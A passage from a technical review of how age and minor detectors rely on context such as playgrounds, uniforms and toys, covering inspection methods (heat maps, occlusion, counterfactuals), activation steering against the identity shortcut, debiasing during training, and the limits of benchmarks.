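Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison, because changing a face from male to female can leave it on a body that looks male. Across all pictures, the models' salary answers were 12.9% higher for men than for women. The gap was 11.2% in pictures where face and body matched and 14.8% where they didn't. The mismatch seems to have enlarged the effect but didn't create it. The seals in offices also show that a detector can handle very odd combinations.

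### Editing pictures of children

The strongest objection to the half of the design that uses photographs of minors is ethical. A child can't give full consent to having their picture altered and run through software, and a parent may not foresee where the altered copies will end up. Collections of children's photographs can also leak or be used for purposes the families never agreed to. These concerns apply even when the pictures are ordinary and only the background changes.

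Much of this work doesn't need children. Tests that change the context around the same adult measure false alarms, and they can show whether a detector relies on playgrounds, toys or uniforms at all. Adults can consent for themselves, and because their dates of birth are known, it is clear when a detector has wrongly flagged one as a minor.

Researchers could also use generated people. Howard and colleagues used only synthetic people in real places, so their edits put no real person in a false setting. Synthetic minors would protect children's privacy in the same way, but a generated person has no date of birth, so the researchers would have to rely on apparent age. The generator may also give children typically childish clothes. Those clothes would be the same in both settings and so wouldn't create a false playground effect, but they might push the detector's scores so high that a playground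 couldn't raise them further. Some companies also don't allow their tools to edit realistic pictures of children.

If researchers use real minors, they can reduce the risks by getting consent from both parent and child, having an independent ethics board approve the study, and storing the pictures on a secure system without publishing them. They could also photograph a teenager in a living room and at a playground instead of editing the pictures. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on the results for adults. There is little reason to involve children if context has no measurable effect on how the detector classifies young-looking adults. If the effect is 28 points, the detector may well be missing teenagers in settings without cues such as swings.

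## Inspecting a model and correcting its use of context

A paired experiment can test only the cues that researchers think of. If a detector reacts to bunk beds, for example, researchers who don't suspect this won't test it by pasting a bunk bed behind a 25-year-old. With inspection methods, researchers start with a picture and the model's answer, then look for what in the picture influenced that answer. The main methods are heat maps, occlusion (covering parts of the image), and generated counterfactuals, which are altered pictures that change the answer. Researchers have tried them on age estimators, classifiers of celebrity faces and other related systems rather than on detectors of minors.

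### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much it seems to have contributed to the model's output. The simplest kind is a saliency map. For each pixel, software calculates how much the score for "child" would change if that pixel changed slightly, and pixels with a large effect appear bright.

Saliency maps tend to be noisy, so many researchers use Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, that layer holds a stack of coarse maps called channels. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly it affects the score, adds the weighted channels together, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry map of the areas that raised the score.

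Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces a network's final score back to the pixels by dividing it among the neurons that produced it, then dividing each neuron's share among its own inputs, layer by layer. Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, used it on networks that sorted the face pictures in Adience into eight age groups. They compared two versions of one network, one that had already learned to estimate age from celebrity pictures and one that had learned only to recognise everyday objects. The maps for the first version concentrated on facial features, while those for the second more often highlighted the background and clothing. The second version was also less accurate, choosing the right age group 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the first. This fits the idea that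 a model with less experience of faces relies more on context, but the researchers compared the maps by eye on a few examples.

Other early studies reached different conclusions about what age classifiers use, perhaps because they examined different pictures. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) found that the eyes and mouth were the most informative parts of a face. *The Deeper, the Better* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to pictures of whole people and reported that the network sometimes predicted age from "very odd patterns in the image".

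### Why a bright toy proves little

In a photo of a man holding a teddy bear, a heat map can be brightest on the bear even if the detector does not rely on toys. Toys often have strong colours and sharp edges, which can light up a heat map regardless of what the model has learned.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, so it did not help tell them apart. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 whether or not the watermark predicted the animal.

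With all five methods that Clark and colleagues tried, the heat maps looked much the same whether or not the watermark had been useful in training. In both cases, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while its usefulness in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

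The study did not include Grad-CAM, and it ignored whether an area counted for or against the answer, so some heat maps may do better. But even an accurate map would only show how much each area contributed to the score for one picture. A developer needs to know how many adults the detector flags as minors because of toys, which the map wouldn't show.

Heat maps also can't highlight something that is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted an artificial patch in some training pictures, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because the patch that caused the error wasn't in the picture. A heat map would likewise fail to show that a detector missed a seventeen-year-old partly because she wasn't wearing a uniform.

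Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanation methods such as heat maps help people find shortcuts. They trained one network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and taught it a shortcut by adding a hospital tag to every X-ray from before puberty. Heat maps could confirm a visible shortcut like this if someone already suspected it and had pictures containing it. They worked less well for a blurred background, and they sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that didn't use one. The team also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog breed classifier was fit for use. Without a hint about what to look for, participants could not detect the shortcuts with any of the explanation methods tested.

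Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a network used a shortcut by adding the cue to pictures that lacked it and counting how often the answer switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time. In the worked example with 200 adults, the detector did not flag 192 of them in the office, but it flagged 20 of those 192 (10.4%) at the playground. That rate is just above the limit for "normal", even though the playground more than triples the detector's false alarms, so a detector of minors needs a much stricter limit.

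Newer methods combine heat maps from a whole dataset, which is more reliable than picking examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of different models with a statistical test. That suits X-rays, where a tag may always be in the same corner, but a playground slide can be anywhere in a photograph. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that averaging can hide a shortcut whose position varies, so it groups pictures with similar maps before looking for patterns. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with software that divides each picture into regions, and found a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. With regions such as "swing" and "face", this method would be a good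 way to list cues for a paired experiment.

### Covering part of the picture

A more direct method is to cover the toy, run the detector again and compare the two scores. This is the opposite of the tests that hid the face, because it keeps the person visible and removes the context.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automated the procedure. Given a concept such as "smiling", a vision-language model finds the 50 pictures in a collection that match it best. It then divides each picture into small patches and picks out the ones that most resemble the concept, typically about 7% of them. The software tries seven ways of filling those patches, including blurring and blacking them out, and keeps the one that removes most of the concept. The effect of the concept in one picture is then:

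effect = output for the original picture − output for the covered picture

If a detector gives the man with the teddy bear a score of 0.62, and 0.41 once the bear is covered, the bear raises the score by 0.21. The method needs only the detector's outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret.

Tokas and colleagues tested image-captioning models by covering parts of pictures. Ties and toasters made several models more likely to describe a man, and cakes and hair dryers a woman. On celebrity faces and everyday scenes, the method's scores matched a reference more closely than those of two older methods. The reference was also made by covering parts of pictures, so the agreement mainly shows that the software covers the right area.

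Covering part of the picture also has problems. A black rectangle is unusual in a picture and may itself change the model's output. Covering a similar area of blank wall would test for this. The rectangle may also hide the man's hands, which carry some information about his age.

Cues that duplicate each other are harder to detect. Suppose a detector gives an adult a score of 0.9 if the picture contains a slide, a swing or both, and 0.3 if it contains neither. In a playground with both, covering either one alone leaves the score at 0.9, so neither seems to have an effect. Researchers would have to cover both at once to see the score fall to 0.3.

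### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different in an image for the model's output to change. An image generator searches for a small, realistic change that has this effect.

In an early example, *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that labelled celebrity faces "young" or "old" with about 91% accuracy. The researchers used a generator that could edit 13 facial attributes, such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. One was age itself, so they held it fixed and let the software change the other 12 until the classifier's label switched. The paper shows three women whom the classifier had labelled "young", and in all three cases the edited face that it labelled "old" has glasses.

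The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that glasses were much more common among people labelled "old". Such an imbalance would be expected to turn a contextual cue into a shortcut, but three faces are too few to show how often glasses changed the answer. The edits also changed several attributes at once.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) extended the idea to a model that estimates age in years. It used the newer diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. One of its two methods compresses a portrait into a short code, adjusts the code until the age estimate approaches a chosen target, and turns the code back into a portrait. When the target was an older age, the edits often added glasses or earrings. In one example, the most obvious difference between the portraits for target ages of 20 and 40 was an earring.

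Ha and Bender then tested the glasses separately. They masked the area around the eyes in several portraits and had an image editor redraw it with glasses. The estimated age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case, and the effect seemed stronger for men. This agrees with NIST's test on one man, in which thick-rimmed glasses also tended to raise the estimates. However, the editor redrew the skin around the eyes along with the glasses, and wrinkles there are also a cue to age. Redrawing the same area without glasses would show how much of the seven years came from the skin.

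Some counterfactuals exploit quirks of one model instead of showing what it generally relies on. To check for this, Ha and Bender gave the altered portraits to a second age estimator. The two models' estimates differed on average by 18% of the age scale for the method that adjusts a code, and by 26% for their other method, which changes pixels directly. Many of the changes evidently had less effect on the second estimator than on the first.

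These generators work on cropped faces, so they can add an earring but can't add a climbing frame in the background. Inspecting a whole-image classifier would require a generator that can change the whole scene without changing the person. Any cue found this way would then need to be tested in a paired experiment, as the glasses did.

### Recognising the person instead of reading the age

The most thoroughly studied shortcut in age estimation relies on the person's identity rather than on clothes or places. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models sometimes recognise the person in a picture and recall an age instead of estimating it from the face, which they call the identity shortcut. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32, because 50 was closer to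 his age when the model's training data ended. A model that did the same with a former child actor could label a photograph of the actor at age ten "adult".

Ideally, researchers would compare each model with a copy that had never learned who the person was. Making such a copy for every celebrity is impractical, so Imgrund and colleagues used the second version of MiVOLO as a stand-in. Its training pictures probably included few celebrities, and the team assumed it recognises nobody.

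MiVOLO and a vision-language model would disagree about ages even if neither recognised anyone. The team therefore measured their average disagreement twice, once on celebrities whom the vision-language model could name and once on a random sample from the same collection, and subtracted:

identity effect = disagreement on recognised people − disagreement on the random sample

| Model | Recognised people, years | Random sample, years | Identity effect, years |
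|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.48 | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.55 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| QwenVL 2.5 | 4.57 | 4.16 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.82 | 7.89 | −0.07 |

Judging by the published margins of error, only the effects for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 are clearly above zero. These effects may be underestimates, because the random sample also consisted of celebrities, and the models probably recognised some of them.

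The result for Qwen 3.5 shows how the subtraction can fail. Qwen 3.5 disagreed with MiVOLO more than any other model did on both sets of pictures. Imgrund and colleagues think it tries to identify everyone in the collection, even when it gets the name wrong, so the shortcut affects both measurements and the subtraction cancels its effect. A result near zero can therefore mean either that a model never uses the shortcut or that it always does.

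The shortcut also made the models look more robust than they were. Adding noise or blur to a picture changed most models' estimates much less for recognised celebrities than for other people, because the recalled age stayed the same. A detector that relied on playgrounds might pass a similar test because blurring the faces would hardly change its answers, and a developer could mistake that for skill at reading blurred faces.

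### Correcting the answer from inside

Telling the models to ignore who the person was, or to concentrate on appearance, made no significant difference. Imgrund and colleagues instead changed the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to answer. The method, called activation steering, has three steps:

1. Give the model pictures of people it recognises and people it doesn't, and record the activations at the end of the question in the first half of the network's layers.
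2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that leads from "recognised" to "not recognised".
3. For every new picture, push the activations in that direction before the model answers.

In symbols:

new activations = old activations + 3 × (average for unrecognised people − average for recognised people)

The team chose the multiplier of 3 by trying values on a separate set of pictures. The weights stay the same, so the model doesn't need retraining, and the extra computing time is negligible. The table gives the mean absolute error, in years, on AgeDB (pictures of celebrities) and FG-Net (pictures of people who aren't famous).

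| Model | AgeDB, before | AgeDB, after | FG-Net, before | FG-Net, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| QwenVL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

Steering cut the error by 10.8% on average. It helped in eight of the ten cases and made the other two slightly worse.

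It is less certain that the improvement came from removing the identity shortcut. The largest gain, 25%, was for Gemma 3 on people who aren't famous. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that models mistake such people for celebrities, but their test of the activations found no sign of this for Gemma 3 in any of the FG-Net pictures. Steering may also have corrected a general tendency to guess ages too high or too low. Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction would help settle the question.

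The results also provide little evidence about people near 18, because only two of the 148 pictures in the FG-Net sample showed someone aged 13 to 20.

### Could the same method work for clothing or place?

Imgrund and colleagues studied only identity, so their results don't establish that a playground or a school blazer has a similar effect on these models, or that steering would remove it. Repeating the work for context would require several changes.

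The comparison model would have to receive no contextual cues. MiVOLO is unsuitable because its body crop includes clothes and some background. A face-based estimator with a tight crop would be better, but it would also disagree with the vision-language model for reasons unrelated to context, and researchers would again have to subtract that disagreement.

The pictures used to find the direction would matter even more. If researchers averaged the activations for ordinary playground photographs and subtracted the average for office photographs, the difference would include youth as well as playgrounds, because the people at playgrounds are younger. Steering against it could make the model worse at recognising children. Paired pictures avoid this:

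context direction = average over people of (activations in the office − activations at the playground)

Each person appears in both settings, so age cancels out as long as the editing doesn't change the face. Uniforms and toys would each need their own pairs, and their directions might be quite different.

Researchers would then have to show that steering reduced the context effect without increasing errors on either adults or minors, especially for people close to 18. They would also need access to the model's activations, which rules out closed models such as Gemini 3 Flash unless their developers do the work.

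A perfect correction could completely remove the influence of a person's name, which is never a sign of how old they look in a photograph. But context does carry some information about age, and removing all of its influence would sometimes do harm.

### Training a model to rely less on context

Developers can also correct a model's use of context during training. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that list the objects in a picture. About 2,200 of the training pictures showed skis with a person and 29 showed skis alone, so a classifier could learn to identify skis by looking for the person.

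The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier and measured how much each object depended on each companion:

bias = average score for "skis" when a person is present / average score for "skis" when no person is present

Both averages include only pictures that contain skis. A ratio well above 1 means the classifier has trouble recognising skis on their own. The team selected the 20 pairs with the highest ratios and tried two ways of training the classifier further.

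One way to correct a model's use of context is to add two penalties on its heat maps during training. For pictures with both skis and a person, the first applies when the map for "skis" overlaps the map for "person". The second keeps both maps close to those of the original classifier, because they could otherwise stop overlapping by shifting to meaningless parts of the picture.

The other way, called feature splitting, divides the features in the network's last layer into two halves. When a training picture shows skis with a person, the classifier learns from both halves. When it shows skis alone, the software replaces the second half with an average of its recent values and lets the classifier learn only through the first half. This forces the first half to learn what skis look like without a person, while the second can still store the context. The rare pictures of skis alone also get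 extra weight. After training, the classifier uses both halves for every picture.

The table gives the results as mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. The last column gives results on a separate collection of pictures that show objects in odd places.

| Training method | Usual companion absent | Usual companion present | Odd places |
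|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 | 42.0 |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 26.4 | 64.9 | 45.3 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 52.1 |
| Extra weight for rare pictures only | 30.4 | 60.8 | Not reported |

Feature splitting improved recognition by 4.3 points when the companion was absent and barely reduced it when the companion was present. Giving extra weight to the rare pictures instead led to a larger gain without the companion but a 5.4-point drop with it.

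Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiments from scratch. Their results were similar for everyday objects, where feature splitting raised the score without the companion from 23.9 to 28.1. On a collection of animal pictures, it lowered the score slightly, from 19.5 to 19.2, where the original team had reported a gain. Kim and colleagues also found that splitting didn't help without the extra weight, and that methods that reduced the bias often made the classifier a little worse at recognising other objects. Some of the most impressive gains for single categories were measured on very few pictures. Singh and colleagues reported an improvement of 24 points for skis, but Kim and colleagues counted only nine test pictures of skis without a person.

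For a minor detector, "child" would replace skis as the object, and "playground" would replace the person as the context. Feature splitting would be the better choice, because the penalty on overlapping maps assumes that the object and its context are in different parts of the picture, whereas a school uniform covers the body that the detector is supposed to examine. But splitting changes only how the network learns from children without the usual context, so it should reduce misses, such as a child in a field, more than false alarms about teachers at playgrounds. To reduce those false alarms, developers would probably also need more training pictures of adults in such places.

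More recent work tries to correct shortcuts that nobody listed beforehand. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* proposes using its grouped heat maps to decide where to intervene. Clark and colleagues' results suggest caution, because training a detector until its maps no longer highlight toys might change the maps more than the detector's reliance on toys. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring accuracy on pictures in which an object appeared without its usual companion.

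### When the face is hidden

The main objection to all these corrections is that context is sometimes the best evidence available, for example when a child has her back to the camera. Singh and colleagues make the same point about objects, which is why they kept half of the features for context.

One reply is to keep context but score it separately. A developer could build one model that sees only the person and another that sees only the clothes and surroundings, then combine them with a published rule:

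odds of a minor = base odds × evidence from the person × (evidence from context)^w

The weight w is 1 if context counts fully and 0 if it doesn't count at all. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the base odds were 0.20, a uniform multiplied them by 30, and the adult's face divided them by 4.

| Picture | w = 1 | w = 0.25 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in a uniform, face clearly visible | 60% | 10% | 5% |
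| Person in a uniform, seen from behind | 86% | 32% | 17% |

With a threshold of 50%, a single weight can avoid flagging the adult and still flag the person seen from behind only if it lies in a fairly narrow range below 1. A rule that uses 0.25 when the face is clear and 1 when it is hidden does both easily. Where adults often wear such uniforms, the operator can set the weight to 0 without retraining. A human reviewer can also see that a flag came mostly from the clothes.

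Giving context less weight protects against errors in unfamiliar settings but loses some accuracy when the pictures in use resemble the training pictures. In that case, giving context full weight is statistically correct even when the face is visible. Someone also has to choose the weights, and a platform that wants to miss as few children as possible will choose differently from one that wants to avoid locking adults out of their accounts.

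The scheme also depends on a person score that is free of context, which is difficult if the score uses the body, because clothes hide the body's outline. A paired experiment can check whether the person score is affected by context. If the same woman changes from a plain jacket into a school blazer, only the context score should change.

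## Benchmarks on varied everyday images

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures on which researchers can compare detectors. It can cover thousands of ordinary scenes, and a detector's errors can show where context might matter. How much the errors show depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. Because the pictures are unedited, a benchmark can't isolate the effect of a uniform the way a paired experiment can.

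### Ten thousand pictures from the web

Kireev and colleagues built the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of 3.3 million captioned web pictures. They downloaded the 2.27 million that were still online and drew 10,000 at random from the 951,217 in which software had found people. Of these, 1,675 show a child, 8,262 do not, and 63 are disputed.

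The dataset is useful for studying context because its pictures were sampled at random, not chosen for looking like scenes from childhood. Some of the children are at a film premiere, at an athletics trial or near a stranded whale. The table gives results for several methods. The last two rows come from Creţu and colleagues, who tested more detectors on the same pictures.

| Method | Input | True positive rate | False positive rate |
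|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model | Caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon's age estimator, midpoint of the age range | Faces | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| Amazon's age estimator, lower end of the range | Faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 or Amazon (lower end) | Caption and faces | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA-7B | Whole picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-7B or caption keywords | Whole picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

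Amazon's tool found no face in 15.5% of the pictures with children. Raising its age threshold couldn't help it detect those children, so its true positive rate peaked at 84.5%. At that threshold, it also flagged 72.1% of the pictures without a child.

LLaVA-7B missed only 12.1% of the pictures with children. It must therefore have flagged some in which Amazon's tool found no face, making up at least 3.4% of all the pictures with children, or about 57. It may have used faces rather than bodies or settings in some of these, because Amazon's tool also overlooks some small or drawn faces.

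### What captions add

A caption resembles a contextual cue in an image because it can correlate with age without showing physical development. Kireev and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each caption referred to a child. The model wrongly classified "loft with twins open to the great room", where the twins are presumably beds, and a caption about a pregnant woman's "baby bump" as referring to children. The team attributes these errors to words associated with children, which would make them similar to flagging an adult in an image because of a toy.

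The model also missed obvious references, such as "group of high school students standing by locker". In another case, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Amazon's tool flagged a picture of a child with a caption that mentioned a playground. The playground was a good contextual clue, but the combined system failed to use it.

The question's wording may explain the playground error, since a caption can mention a playground without referring to a child. Creţu and colleagues instead asked whether the picture was more likely than not to contain a child, which encourages the model to infer one from the scene. With that question, the true positive rate rose from 45.9% to 58.6%, and the false positive rate from 3.3% to 6.2%. The question also defined a child as anyone under 18 and mentioned fictional children, so inference from context may explain only part of the change.

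Searching captions for keywords is cruder. The word "child" or "children" appeared in the captions of only about one in ten pictures that contained a child. A list of 556 terms, matched as whole words, found 46.0% of the pictures that contained a child and wrongly flagged 6.7% of those that didn't.

The 93.9% result in the table used the same keyword list but matched parts of words too, so a search for "brat" also found "celebration". Without the keywords, LLaVA-7B with access to the caption had a true positive rate of 89.8% and a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding them raised the true positive rate by 4.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 22 points, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged pictures then contained no child.

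With another version of LLaVA, whole-word matching gave 92.1% true positives and 15.6% false positives, compared with 94.0% and 32.4% for fragment matching. Most of the extra false positives therefore came from fragments that happened to match parts of unrelated words, and the 35.0% figure is almost no evidence of whether detectors rely on toys or playgrounds.

### Pictures selected for their faces

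Creţu and colleagues also labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a web collection of pictures in which software had found a face. Of these, 237 show a child and 1,748 do not. The ranking of the two main detectors reversed on these pictures. Both Amazon results below use the midpoint rule.

| Detector | Children in the Wild: true / false positives | LAION-Face: true / false positives |
|---|---|---|
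| Amazon | 61.0% / 2.5% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.9% / 10.9% | 80.2% / 3.0% |

Amazon's true positive rate rose by 25 points, presumably in large part because the new pictures all had faces. LLaVA-7B flagged a smaller share of both groups, as expected if it partly relied on scenery, since a picture dominated by a face has less room for swings and toys. But the collections differ in other ways, including how many drawings and statues they contain and how large the people appear. With only 237 pictures of children, LLaVA's true positive rate is also uncertain by about five points in either direction.

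The LAION-Face pictures also allow a comparison of MiVOLO with and without the body crop:

| Version of MiVOLO | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 59.1% | 1.5% |
| Face and body | 59.1% | 1.3% |

Including the body made no difference to the true positive rate, and the gap in false positives amounts to about four pictures. This fits the earlier finding that the body barely reduces MiVOLO's average error when the face is visible. The collection leaves out pictures without a detectable face, so it can't be used to measure what the body contributes when the face is hidden. On the more varied Children in the Wild pictures, LLaVA-7B found more children than either version of MiVOLO.

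### Why one system scored 99%

Caetano and colleagues reported a much higher true positive rate, 99.0%, for a version of LLaVA. They tested it on pictures from #PraCegoVer, a collection of Brazilian Instagram posts with captions and written descriptions. They searched the text for Portuguese keywords on nine themes, including childhood, family, school, beach and work, and sampled 500 posts for each theme. From these they picked 701 pictures of identifiable children. They also chose 663 pictures without children, some of them to confuse the models.

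The model wrongly flagged 24.4% of the pictures without children. Creţu and colleagues argue that using caption keywords to select the pictures of children made the task easier and may have inflated the 99.0%. One possible reason is that people write "first day at school" under pictures with uniforms and satchels, and a model that relies on those cues would do unusually well on such pictures.

The Children in the Wild results allow a rough check of that argument. Of the pictures with children, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 11.2% that Amazon's tool missed, and Amazon's tool flagged 29.4% that DeepSeek-V3 missed. The two therefore agreed on 34.7%, which is enough to calculate how well Amazon's tool did on each kind of caption. A similar calculation works for a version of LLaVA and the list of 556 keywords.

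| Detector | Children found, caption signals a child | Children found, caption doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (faces only) | 76% | 54% |
| LLaVA-7B with Vicuna (picture and caption) | 97% | 85% |

Children are easier to find in pictures chosen by their captions. Amazon's tool, which estimates age from faces and never reads the caption, also benefits from this selection, and by more points. Typical scenes probably don't explain its gain. A simpler explanation is that people mention children in a caption when a child is the main subject, with a large and visible face. LLaVA's 97% comes partly from reading the captions, so it overstates how easy the pictures themselves were.

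The same explanation could account for much of the 99.0%. Caetano and colleagues kept only identifiable children and excluded cartoons, whereas Children in the Wild includes drawings and children facing away from the camera. Typical scenes may also have helped, but nobody has separated their effect from the effect of clearer faces.

Another possible cause is that the team tried 24 versions of LLaVA with three questions each and reported the best of the 72 results, selecting and scoring it on the same pictures. This probably added little, because every combination found at least 95.3% of the children, apart from those using one poorly performing family of models.

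The results from that poorly performing family, which uses the Mistral language model, complicate the case for inflation. With the simplest question, it found about 87% of the children in the Brazilian pictures and wrongly flagged about 6% of the other pictures. Creţu and colleagues got almost the same result from a Mistral version on Children in the Wild, 87.8% and 6.6%, although those pictures should have been harder. The results did differ with Vicuna, another language model, at about 98% and 17% on the Brazilian pictures and 90.0% and 8.0% on Children in the Wild.

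The Mistral comparison is weak evidence because the model was very sensitive to wording. When the question also included an instruction to ignore cartoons, the model found only about 40% of the children.

The labels may have favoured models that use context. Where a teenager could have passed for an adult, the researchers consulted the caption and description. In one example, they counted young people in uniforms in a college advertisement as children, partly because of that context. The label may well be correct, but a model that responds to uniforms would classify such pictures correctly without assessing anyone's maturity.

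### False alarms in child-like scenes

Caetano and colleagues deliberately included some test pictures without children whose scenes and objects resembled those in the pictures of children. They later ran the best model on all 272,245 pictures in their cleaned collection, and it flagged 15.4% of them. At its test false positive rate of 24.4%, it would have flagged more than 15.4% even if the collection contained no children, so the 663 test pictures must have been more likely to cause false alarms than the collection as a whole.

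A model that relied on context would behave this way, but so would one that had more chances to make a mistake, since many Instagram posts may show no people. It would be useful to compare results for adults in child-like scenes with results for adults elsewhere, but the published totals don't allow this.

The model wrongly flagged a picture of a woman holding two dolls, and Caetano and colleagues suggest that it associated the dolls with children. It may equally have mistaken the dolls for children, and replacing them with a teddy bear would help to distinguish the two explanations. The model also wrongly detected children in crowds of adults and missed teenagers who looked mature.

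The same model did much worse on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large Google collection, where it found 71.7% of the children and wrongly flagged 16.2% of the other pictures. Many pictures labelled "Girl" showed adult women, and some pictures of children had no child label, so the worse results may not be due to removing the child-like scenes.

Labelling errors would have to be very common to explain the drop on their own. If the model still found 99% of real children and flagged 16% of adults, about a third of the pictures labelled as children would have to show only adults to bring the measured rate down to 71.7%. Caetano and colleagues describe many such errors but don't count them.

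The prompt is another likely cause of the fall from 99.0% to 71.7%. It excluded children whose faces weren't visible, while the Open Images labels included them, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would have lost points. The fall therefore can't be used to measure how much the first score depended on typical scenes.

### Portraits in the NIST tests

The largest tests of age estimators use NIST's official portraits, about 11 million of them according to Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*. NIST updated its results on 6 November 2026, and Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* compares up to 61 algorithms. On 6.2 million Mexican visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute errors were:

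| Age group | Lowest error, years |
|---|---|
| 12 and under | 0.91 |
| 13 to 17 | 1.45 |
| 18 to 64 | 2.6 |
| 65 and over | 3.0 |

An error of 1.45 years for teenagers on visa portraits is very good, and an algorithm that relied only on associating toys and uniforms with childhood could not have achieved it. But the test can't show whether an algorithm that estimates age well from faces would also be influenced by a swing in the background. This limitation matters much more for a detector that receives the whole picture than for one that receives a tight face crop.

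The official photographs vary somewhat. Those from airports have uneven lighting, different head angles and eyewear. *Beyond accuracy* reports that the algorithms, on average, accepted about 51% to 70% of 24-year-olds as 25 or older on immigration application photographs, depending on demographic group, and about 47% to 80% on border photographs. The type of photograph seems to matter, though the people photographed may also differ.

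Biometric Update found that only one of 61 algorithms kept wrongful acceptances of underage people below 1% for both sexes, at two legal age limits and on every type of photograph tested. It also reported a warning from Yoti, which sells age-estimation software, that results from different tests are comparable only when the image conditions are similar. If that is true of selfies and passport photographs, it should be even more true of visa portraits and photographs of a school sports day.

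Average errors also do not show whether ages were overestimated or underestimated. The earlier analysis found that algorithms tended to overestimate young people's ages. Such errors would cause a system that detects minors to miss teenagers, although the tendency does not show whether context contributed.

Tests of vision-language models can have the same gap. *VLAgeBench* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision, all since superseded, on two collections of face pictures. On one of them, FG-Net, GPT-4o's age estimates were off by 3.73 years on average, and they averaged 3.27 years too low. Most of the error was therefore underestimation, which would tend to flag young adults as minors at a threshold of 18. These models can process an entire scene, but face pictures show little of one, so the test reveals little about whether the models misuse context.

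### The breakdowns a benchmark would need

None of these benchmarks reports separate error rates for different settings or kinds of clothing. Biometric Update's analyses of the NIST results cover age, sex, region of origin, resolution and type of photograph. For each picture, Children in the Wild supplies the web address, caption, label, number of people and codes for checking that the file hasn't changed, but it has no field for a playground or a school uniform.

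An overall score can hide a detector's reliance on the setting. In an invented example, detectors A and B process the same 1,000 pictures of children and 5,000 of adults, but only B relies on the setting.

| Pictures | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in child-typical settings | 800 | 90% | 96% |
| Children elsewhere | 200 | 90% | 66% |
| Adults in child-typical settings | 200 | 8% | 56% |
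| Adults elsewhere | 4,800 | 8% | 6% |
| All children | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| All adults | 5,000 | 8% | 8% |

The detectors have the same overall rates, but B wrongly flags more than half of the adults at playgrounds and in classrooms as minors, and it misses a third of the children elsewhere. Pictures of adults in those places, or of children outside them, are too rare to affect the overall rates much.

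To test whether a detector relies on contextual cues, a benchmark would need separate labels for the setting, clothing style and any toys or school equipment. It would also need to record how much of each person's face is visible and their approximate age, so that researchers could compare similar people in different settings.

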